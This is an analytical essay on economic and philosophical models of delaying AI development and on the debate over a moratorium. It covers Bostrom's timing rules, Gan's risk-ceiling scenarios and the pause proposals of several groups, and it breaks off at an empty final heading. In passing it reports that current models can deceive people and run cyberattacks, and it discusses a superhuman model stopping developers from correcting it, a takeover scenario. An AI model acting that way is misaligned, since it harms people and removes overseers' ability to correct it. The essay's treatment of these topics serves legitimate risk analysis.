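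## What mathematical models say about delaying AI

Cost-benefit studies compare sums of money and mostly leave out how long to delay AI. Several economists and philosophers have modelled that question. For the same starting risk, their answers range from no delay to decades, mainly because they disagree about whose survival counts and how quickly safety research reduces the risk during a delay.

### How much risk economic growth can justify

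In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones models a planner who can use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year. The planner must decide when to stop using it. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the best stopping time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Let *v* be the worth of a year of life, measured in years of a person's current consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by a tenth and puts a hundredth of *v* at risk, so the planner should continue as long as

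0.01 × *v* < 0.10

which means until *v* reaches 10. Say it is 6 today. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more and have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises.

If each doubling of consumption adds as much satisfaction as the last, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10, and by then the planner has accepted a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4.4 percent. If each adds a quarter as much, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at 2.4 percent. Someone who wants AI mainly for higher incomes, and who thinks rich people gain little from getting richer, should therefore tolerate only a small risk.

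Jones's planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, according to Bostrom. The planner is then weighing the lives AI might save against the lives it might end, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra purchases do.

### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. He argues that people now alive might gain from superintelligence even if it is very dangerous, because without it they will all die anyway. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

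His simplest calculation uses life expectancy. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and live for about 1,400 more years on average. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

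so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable.

*The Economics of p(doom)* puts the limit at 0.28 percent for a similar choice about AI that speeds up economic growth. The gap between 0.28 and 97 percent shows how much the limit depends on what AI delivers if it works and how people value it. If Bostrom's AI added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, his limit would fall to 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure also has little bearing on a pause, because it compares developing AI with never developing it, and a pause would only delay it. Similarly, a patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still do better to wait a year for a more skilful surgeon.

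### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, the planner chooses the launch date. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but some people die before they can benefit from AI.

The trade-off reduces to a simple rule. Let *P* be the remaining risk that a launch kills everyone, *r* the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks *P*, and *m* the yearly hazard of waiting, here the chance of dying from ordinary causes. A person benefits only by being alive at the launch and surviving it. After *t* years the chance of both is

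*e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*)

A little more waiting lowers the first factor at the rate *m* and raises the second at the rate *rP*/(1 − *P*). Waiting therefore pays as long as

*r* × *P*/(1 − *P*) > *m*

The rule leaves out the ordinary years that people enjoy before the launch, which hardly matter next to 1,400.

Bostrom sets *m*, the yearly risk of death without AI, at 2.5 percent, because people have 40 years left on average. Under the rule, waiting is better as long as it raises the chance of surviving a launch by a larger percentage each year than *m*. Suppose the risk *P* that a launch kills everyone starts at 50 percent, and safety work shrinks it by 5 percent of its current value each year. The chance of survival grows by 5 percent a year at first, so waiting is better. That growth slows to 2.5 percent a year after about 8 years, when *P* reaches one third. Under the rule, launching is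 then better, even with a one in three chance of killing everyone.

If the risk starts at 5 percent, *P*/(1 − *P*) is 1/19, so *r* has to exceed 19 × 2.5 = 47.5 percent to justify a delay. At that rate, compounded continuously, safety research removes about 38 percent of the remaining risk each year. If it removes less, the rule is to launch at once.

This is rough arithmetic, but it comes close to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom calculated with a fuller formula.

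| Starting risk | Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay, simple rule | Best delay, Bostrom's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 6.3 months | 6.8 months |
| 50% | 1% | None | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

(One cell of Bostrom's table looks like a misprint. For a 95 percent risk that shrinks by 1 percent a year it gives 14.3 years, while his formula gives about 31.)

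The longest delays occur when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very fast, it soon makes AI safe enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Someone who cares only about people now alive and thinks safety research is nearly useless therefore has no reason to support a pause, unless the risk is close to the 97 percent limit.

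Bostrom tests several changes to the model. If people value a year of life 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. The best delay also lengthens somewhat if people dislike gambling with their lives. Few, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them.

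The assumption about medicine matters more than these, because the short delays in Bostrom's tables depend on AI abolishing ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 years of life on average instead of 1,400, the best wait under his formula would be about 30 years in the example that starts with a 50 percent risk, by which time the risk would have fallen to 11 percent.

### Counting humanity's survival instead of individual lives

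Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He credits Binder with a 2021 model that weighs the danger of launching AI against the background danger to humanity as a whole. For a planner who cares about the survival of the species, the only hazard of waiting is extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. Ordinary deaths don't count, because new generations replace the old.

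If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI is 5 percent, waiting is worthwhile when safety work removes more than about 2 percent of the remaining AI risk each year. The threshold is 38 percent when the planner counts individual deaths.

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a planner who counts individual deaths would launch AI immediately, while one who counts only extinction would wait about 16 years, until the risk was near 1 percent. The two planners recommend opposite policies even though they agree on every fact about AI. Better evidence about AI could change both recommendations but might not make them agree.

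About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly a billion would die during the 16-year delay, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Launching at once, however, would expose everyone alive, and everyone who might live later, to a 5 percent risk that waiting longer could have cut to 1 percent.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish their importance. Bostrom acknowledges this limit openly, but Häggström replies that the disclaimer lets Bostrom deny responsibility for reckless advice, and that Bostrom chose which half of the question to publish first.

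Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He gives no survey evidence for this, but it's a reasonable guess, since many people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They may want their children to grow up, or the world to carry on after them.

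His objection about consent is harder to answer. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. But a vote would not remove the conflict between people's interests. By the simple rule, someone with an 8 percent yearly chance of dying should want an immediate launch at a 50 percent risk, while the average person should want to wait 8 years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and points out that the old and the sick have the most to lose from delay.

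In comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers challenged its treatment of future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people of the distant future.

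The commenter accepted that governments care less about future people, but said that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. This is a strong reply because even a modest concern for the future makes the best launch date later, since extinction would permanently end that future. The objections don't refute Bostrom's arithmetic, but they make it a poor guide to policy on its own. Bostrom himself writes that it doesn't support any particular policy.

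### The danger of standing still

In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is dangerous only because people die of ordinary causes. But companies would still run their existing AI models during a pause, and those models might also cause a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) separate risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress. These correspond to the state hazard and step hazard in Gan's model.

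Suppose the newest model carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe for each month it runs, and moving to its successor carries a one-off chance of 5 percent. A company that makes the move over a year faces a total risk of about

12 × 0.2 + 5 = 7.4 percent

If it takes two years and learns nothing about safety, the total risk rises to 24 × 0.2 + 5 = 9.8 percent. To break even, researchers would have to use the extra year to cut the danger of the step almost in half, from 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

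*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a second preprint by Gan (2026), quantifies this problem. Its scenario starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Development at full speed takes 18 months and, as in the earlier model, carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not estimates.

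One policy in the paper sets the share of a company's chips that goes to each use. It cuts the share for capability research from the usual half to 7.7 percent and raises the share for safety research from 5 to 25 percent. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this policy raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

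Gan also tests a rule that makes researchers use models from 21 months earlier. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the probability by 16.8 points, because it slows the last stretch most, when the models are most dangerous. In ten versions of the scenario where safety research is effective, fixed shares lower the probability by 15 to 71 points. The same kind of slowdown can therefore raise the probability modestly or lower it greatly, depending on what safety researchers achieve during it.

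### Compute overhang

Gan finds that a pause in which nobody learns anything can leave a company with less time to spend on each of the later, more dangerous models. In the scenario, available compute doubles every six months whether or not companies use it for research. A company that pauses for 12 months therefore resumes with four times the compute and advances faster than it would have without the pause.

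A pause at the start of the scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though safety research contributes nothing. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability, because the company has a more dangerous model while it waits.

Compute overhang thus reduces the risk in this model, although people usually cite it as an argument against pausing. The result depends on the assumption that a step of a given size is equally dangerous at any speed. If doubling the speed instead made each month four times as dangerous, a company that made the same progress in half the time would face twice the total danger.

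Gan accepts that a fast catch-up could add risk for this reason, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the same possibility. Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire and adds that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems first. He also worries that researchers may keep improving algorithms while training is on hold. In an extreme case, dangerous models might run on consumer hardware by the time the pause ends, and nobody could control who built them.

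Nobody has measured how the danger of AI progress depends on its speed, so it is unclear whether overhang would help or harm. A government could avoid much of the overhang by also halting new data centres. But in Gan's model, if compute does not grow, a pause in which nothing is learned adds exposure without any compensating benefit.

### Limiting both danger and delay

A government that slows AI development might want to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling would limit the hazard that companies may create each month, and the deadline would be meant to end the slowdown before a rival country could take the lead. Gan asks whether a government can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

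In the scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or just under 5 percent in total. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if every chip is used for safety research. The task therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the government has 30 months (18 + 12) to complete it.

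If safety research turns out to be less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises, however it divides the chips. It must then accept more danger or more delay, or find some other way to make AI safer.

The 0.57 threshold is a minimum because it leaves no chips for developing the next models. In a plan Gan describes, companies freeze capability research for the first year and put every chip into safety, then follow the normal development path 12 months late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

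At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. (The 75 percent assumes more productive safety research than the 8 percent does, so a like-for-like comparison would favour the plan even more.)

The plan loses 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but the loss would feel larger because customers would get no services for 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because compute keeps growing, so most of the value comes in the later years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan freezes capabilities for 7.5 months and loses 4.1 percent of the value of services over five years, but about half of their value over the first two years. It leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe.

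All of this depends on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. In the scenario, a month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of the chips removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. That compounds to 64 percent a year, more than six times the 10 percent that Bostrom calls moderate progress. Gan chose the figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. At Bostrom's moderate rate, safety research would be about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and no plan could come close to keeping both promises.

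A government that believes the lower risk estimates can promise the same ceiling with much less productive research. If it started from a 5 percent risk and kept the original ceiling, the minimum productivity would drop from 57 percent to roughly 11 percent of the assumed level. When Gan reruns the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the productivity thresholds stay the same only because the ceiling falls in proportion.

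Gan released the paper as a preprint, before peer review. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked the output. Other economists could find mistakes in the algebra fairly easily, but mistakes in the inputs would be much harder to find because nobody has data to check them against.

### What a month of delay is worth

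Gan's formula for the value of a month's pause is

*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the protection that researchers gain during the month (in Bostrom's rule, *m* is the hazard of waiting), *A* is all the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of pausing for a month. At the start of the scenario, *A* is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and *w* is only about 0.002. Almost all of the pause's value therefore comes from *m*.

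The next table uses this formula to compare pauses that differ only in what happens to the chips. It leaves out the growth of compute.

| Use of the chips during a one-month pause at the start | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Capability chips move to safety research | −6.6 points |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | −3.0 points |
| All chips serve customers | −1.4 points |
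| Any use, if safety research teaches nothing | +0.06 points |

Using the chips to serve customers during a pause still lowers the risk because Gan assumes that companies learn something about safety by studying the models they run. Moving the chips from capability work to safety research instead makes a month of pause almost five times as valuable. Since the value of a pause is roughly the value of the safety research done during it, a law that stops training but ignores what companies do with the idle chips could waste most of the benefit.

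A month of pause is worth less the later it comes in development, because there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent and the model in operation during the pause is more dangerous. If safety research keeps its usual share, a pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16 of the 18-month development period.

Bostrom favours pausing late, after an AI with human-level abilities is finished but before it is widely released. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study that AI instead of guessing from weaker ones. In one of his examples, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk nearly in half. For a starting risk of 20 percent, he recommends waiting that long before releasing the AI widely. If such an AI is still five years away,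 he would speed up its development and then pause.

Bostrom's late pause would delay deployment, while most campaigners want a pause in development. It also depends on keeping a finished system safely contained. The main harm Bostrom counts from waiting is ordinary deaths, at about 2.5 percent a year, although he tests a version in which that rate doubles. In Gan's scenario, merely running the final model after full-speed development carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. If that is even roughly right, the worst time to pause would be when a superintelligence has been built and is waiting to be deployed. The late pause becomes much more attractive if a company can contain the system.

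Gan tests whether better research opportunities could justify a later pause. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the beginning. The best starting time moves to month 9 only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless for later models. In that case, pausing in month 9 instead of immediately lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

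Gan's scenario begins only when AI can do all software engineering, so an early pause in it is not necessarily a pause today. Bostrom's argument for moving quickly before that point depends on the sudden burst of safety progress he expects later. He has good reasons to expect some improvement, but he made up the rates of progress to illustrate the idea.

He also examines what happens if researchers can test a finished AI to learn how dangerous it is. The AI fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly. In one example, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the delay by two years and raises the risk slightly, because the planner no longer holds back systems that keep passing. In all eight of his examples, a pause whose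 length depends on the test results does better than a fixed one, although the gains are small because he assumes the tests are crude.

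## The arguments for and against a moratorium

People who argue about whether to pause AI often have different plans in mind. Some would stop a few large projects for months, while others would outlaw a whole class of AI until scientists agree that it is safe. Many objections work against only some of these plans.

### What each proposal would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Labs were to spend the time developing shared safety rules and improving existing models. If they did not pause, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter said the pause should be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how to verify it. Labs have since trained models more powerful than GPT-4, so the proposed limit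 is out of date.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call for a treaty that bans work on superintelligence everywhere, with no end date. They suggest it might have to be strict enough to stop anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient and powerful. Soares would still allow narrow AI, such as systems for cancer research or safer self-driving cars, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*.

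In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories would lift the prohibition only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The statement includes no test for either condition. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. Some evidence on public support comes from a poll quoted by a reader of the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). Only 5 percent of respondents supported fast, unregulated development.

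PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, similarly called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for voice models and for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Companies could still sell access to their existing models and make them more secure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years.

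Pacing plans let development continue. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, had signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies within days (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, to be used if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, perhaps because it left open when to use those tools.

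The AI Futures Project, the research group whose judgements Gan used, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a deal in which the United States and China verify each other's slowdown while several companies in several countries keep advancing slowly. The companies would let outsiders inspect everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

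In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has agreed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. In November, Amodei also asked for legal speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

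| Proposal | What stops | For whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence | Everyone, by treaty | No end date |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
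| PauseAI | Training of the strongest general-purpose models | Everyone, by treaty | Safe development under democratic control |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | – |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Rapid progress towards superintelligence | All major powers, by agreement | 2040 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Companies in democracies, then others if possible | No end date |
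| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The largest training runs, except for narrow models | Frontier developers | No end date |

The 2025 statement would forbid creating superintelligence, while the 2023 letter and Hendrycks would forbid large training runs. Regulators can detect a large run by the chips and electricity it uses, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which run will produce a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone might therefore let companies keep training more powerful models until they are very close to creating one. A ban on large runs avoids this, but it also stops harmless models.

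### The case for stopping

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, calls for a pause now and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he also made the argument that people may get only one chance:

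1. Developers have tested their safety methods only on models that are weaker than people in important ways.
2. Those methods may fail on a model that is stronger than its supervisors.
3. If they fail on a strong enough model, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.
4. So nobody should build such a model without good reason, in advance, to expect the methods to work.

Irving supports the second premise with a story about Sparrow, a model DeepMind worked on around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. That training didn't carry over when they then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems.

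DeepMind could see that failure and try again, so the story doesn't support the third premise. Irving thinks a serious failure in a superhuman model would be different because the model might prevent its developers from trying again. He recalls that he and Amodei already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Results from weaker models can make either view more plausible but can't settle which is right.

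Even if the argument is sound, it only justifies stopping before anyone builds a model that people couldn't correct. It supports a pause today if that point may be close, or if nobody will recognise it in time. Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years, though he accepts that it could take 10 to 20. On the longer timeline, researchers could study several more generations of models before stopping.

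Another argument is that safety research needs time as well as money. Some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next, and governments need months or years to write rules and train inspectors. If AI speeds up the development of stronger models, safety teams have fewer months to do the same work. Amodei accepts this argument and thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman has also said that OpenAI may have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

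Irving adds that a pause of a few months just before a dangerous training run, unlike a research grant, would let a company use safer algorithms even if they were two to ten times slower. In a race, the company would probably reject them because a rival with a faster method would win.

The argument from time is weaker if AI can do much of the safety research. Irving himself thinks that theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, since models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. A better model might then produce more safety research in a month than people and older models could in a year, though people would still need to be able to trust its work.

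The argument for a pause at a low risk takes a different form:

1. Continuing on the present path carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe.
2. A slower path leads to most of the same benefits at a lower risk.
3. The difference in risk is worth more than the cost of the delay.
4. So governments should choose the slower path.

The argument for a moratorium doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, since on the earlier figures, cutting the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent is worth more than a year's GDP. The second premise, that a pause would lower the risk, needs the most evidence, because slower development with the same 5 percent risk would only postpone the danger.

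Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, come closest to comparing the risks of faster and slower AI development. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the probability is much lower, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He thinks AI development should probably slow down now. He gives no figure for a slower path, so even his estimate doesn't show how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

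### What researchers' own estimates add

Researchers often state their own estimates of the risk when they argue for a policy. Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in less than ten years at more than 50 percent. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10 percent. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's models safe, puts it above 10 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

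These people are well known partly because they are worried, so their estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The estimates also don't predict very well which policies these people support. Hinton and Hubinger give similar figures, but Hinton signed the 2025 call for a prohibition and Hubinger works for a company that continues to train frontier models.

Irving uses 50 percent loosely, to mean that several basic debates about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. That is a good reason not to wait for everyone to agree, but a poor basis for the number, because a debate can remain open even when one side is much more likely to be right.

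It also creates a problem for the pause he wants. If only a superintelligence could settle the debates, they would still be open after ten years, and the pause would have no natural end. Irving hopes that theory can help. His new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to imitate the problem of supervising something smarter than its supervisor. If a training method were proven to fail under some conditions, companies could abandon it.

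Supporters of a pause also have to decide how much risk they would accept when it ends. In an online discussion, one of them suggested about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of GPT models. Another participant replied that this amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. In the earlier break-even calculation, a risk of 0.01 percentage points costs Americans

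0.01 × $34 trillion = $340 billion

or a little over 1 percent of a year's GDP. A new generation of models might well be worth that much, so the suggested limit isn't unreasonably strict. The difficulty is that no existing test could distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100. The same supporter would accept a higher risk if there were a concrete plan to use AI against pandemics and other threats, so the limit depends on the benefits as well.

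### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a moratorium is that people would lose the benefits of stronger AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Irving replies that society has hardly begun to use the models it has, which he calls a product overhang. He thinks people would keep finding better uses for them even if training stopped for ten years. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, also points out that people could keep using today's chatbots exactly as before. This is a good answer to the fear that a pause would stop economic growth. It is less convincing for a disease that only a stronger model could help cure, and Irving admits there is a trade-off.

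Hendrycks's exceptions for narrow models would preserve some of the medical benefits. He also said that frontier companies other than Google assign few people to health care, some at most one, because their revenue comes from coding. But current staffing doesn't show what a stronger general-purpose model could do for biologists.

Another objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that safety methods improve through trial and feedback on real models, so a pause would leave researchers with too little to learn from. Amodei agrees that this was true in 2023, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models give researchers plenty to study, because they can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. Researchers could keep studying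 these models during a pause in training, so he thinks the need for models to study now supports slowing down.

The objection is still a reason to expect a pause to be useful for only a limited time. Researchers would eventually learn most of what they can from existing models, and by Irving's own reasoning, some of those lessons may not apply to a superhuman model. A pause lasting many years would therefore have to rely more on theory, and nobody yet knows how much progress to expect there.

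Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected to Hendrycks's plan on the same panel, saying that enforcing a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Computers are everywhere, and the chips that train AI can do other work, so a government determined to prevent all dangerous training might have to monitor what everyone uses their computers for.

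The best reply to Hodak's objection is that Hendrycks wants to stop only the biggest training runs, which need enormous data centres that inspectors could visit without checking personal computers. But inspecting only large data centres would become less effective during a longer pause, because better algorithms would let dangerous runs use fewer chips. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it would need only about 100 after ten years, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses and universities. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips shows how far a permanent ban might have to reach. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a short pause on the largest runs but much stronger against an indefinite ban, unless the law also restricts chips or research on algorithms.

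Some critics fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. The 2025 statement's requirement of scientific consensus could have this effect, because a few determined sceptics could deny for decades that a consensus exists. Governments could write an expiry date into the law and require a new vote to extend the pause. But supporters who think the first failure may leave no chance to recover have good reason to reject an automatic end, since AI might be no safer by then. Supporters would have to accept some risk that the pause ends too early or never ends.

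A related fear is that a moratorium would drive investors away. Companies build data centres partly because they expect to sell stronger models, and if the law forbids those, they might also cut the safety teams that depend on the same money. Hendrycks's plan would reduce the damage by letting companies sell the models they have. Thornhill also replies, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, that a disaster could provoke a public backlash and much harsher rules. A pause that prevented one might be better for investors than no pause. Those who want a permanent ban, though, intend it partly to reduce investment in stronger AI.

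The last major objection is about motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies can slow down without anyone's approval and sees their requests for government help as requests for protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant firms should write the rules for everyone. The *Irish Times* raised the possibility of "a cosy cartel, with captured regulators". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep an American monopoly.

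Amodei has given critics some grounds for suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to go public. Irving, who supports a pause, partly agrees with Sacks. He thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow AI substantially, and complains that the company heads want to discuss only measures that others must also adopt.

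Their defenders can reply that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers, and that companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei wants a legal waiver for this reason. The Irish Times adds that governments rightly regulate other dangerous industries, such as banking and nuclear energy, whatever the motives of those industries' leaders.

The suspicion also applies more to some plans than to others. A cap on training would stop the leading companies from moving ahead while weaker ones caught up, so a monopolist would be unlikely to want one. Joint standards written by the leaders, or audits that only they can afford, would protect them much better. Concern about a cartel is therefore a reason to scrutinize pacing more closely than a full pause. The motive also doesn't explain the campaigners at PauseAI or MIRI, who have no AI business to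 protect.

### Pacing and safety spending without a long pause

Some people who fear superintelligence think slowing AI development isn't enough. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". His organisation, ControlAI, has shown members of the US Congress a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament to ban superintelligence.

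Miotti's objection holds only if the extra time produces nothing of value. If safety research makes progress, companies will have better methods by the time they reach a dangerous model. But he is right that pacing does not guarantee this progress, and companies could reach a dangerous model on schedule without it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies take enough time to make their models safe, which partly answers this concern.

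Amodei still rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so if Amodei still opposed it, his real disagreement with the campaigners would be about benefits and safety. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks developers can build powerful AI safely.

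Others want far more spending on safety and would accept at most a limited delay. They can point to work that doesn't require anyone to pause AI research. Irving, for example, wants governments to strengthen their defences against biological and cyber attacks, which any country can do alone. More money could also pay for better security at AI companies and for ways to control models that may be untrustworthy. People who prefer this approach can accept a high estimate of the danger, as some of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey did.

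The best argument for these measures is that they would help whether or not a pause ever comes. A country with strong defences is safer if development continues, and a pause is more useful if many trained researchers are ready to use it. The weakness of this approach is that the work must be finished in time. A government that funds the work but cannot slow development has no good option if its researchers say they need another year. The tools requested in the staff letter would reduce that weakness without committing anyone to a pause now.

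### If everyone accepted the same risk

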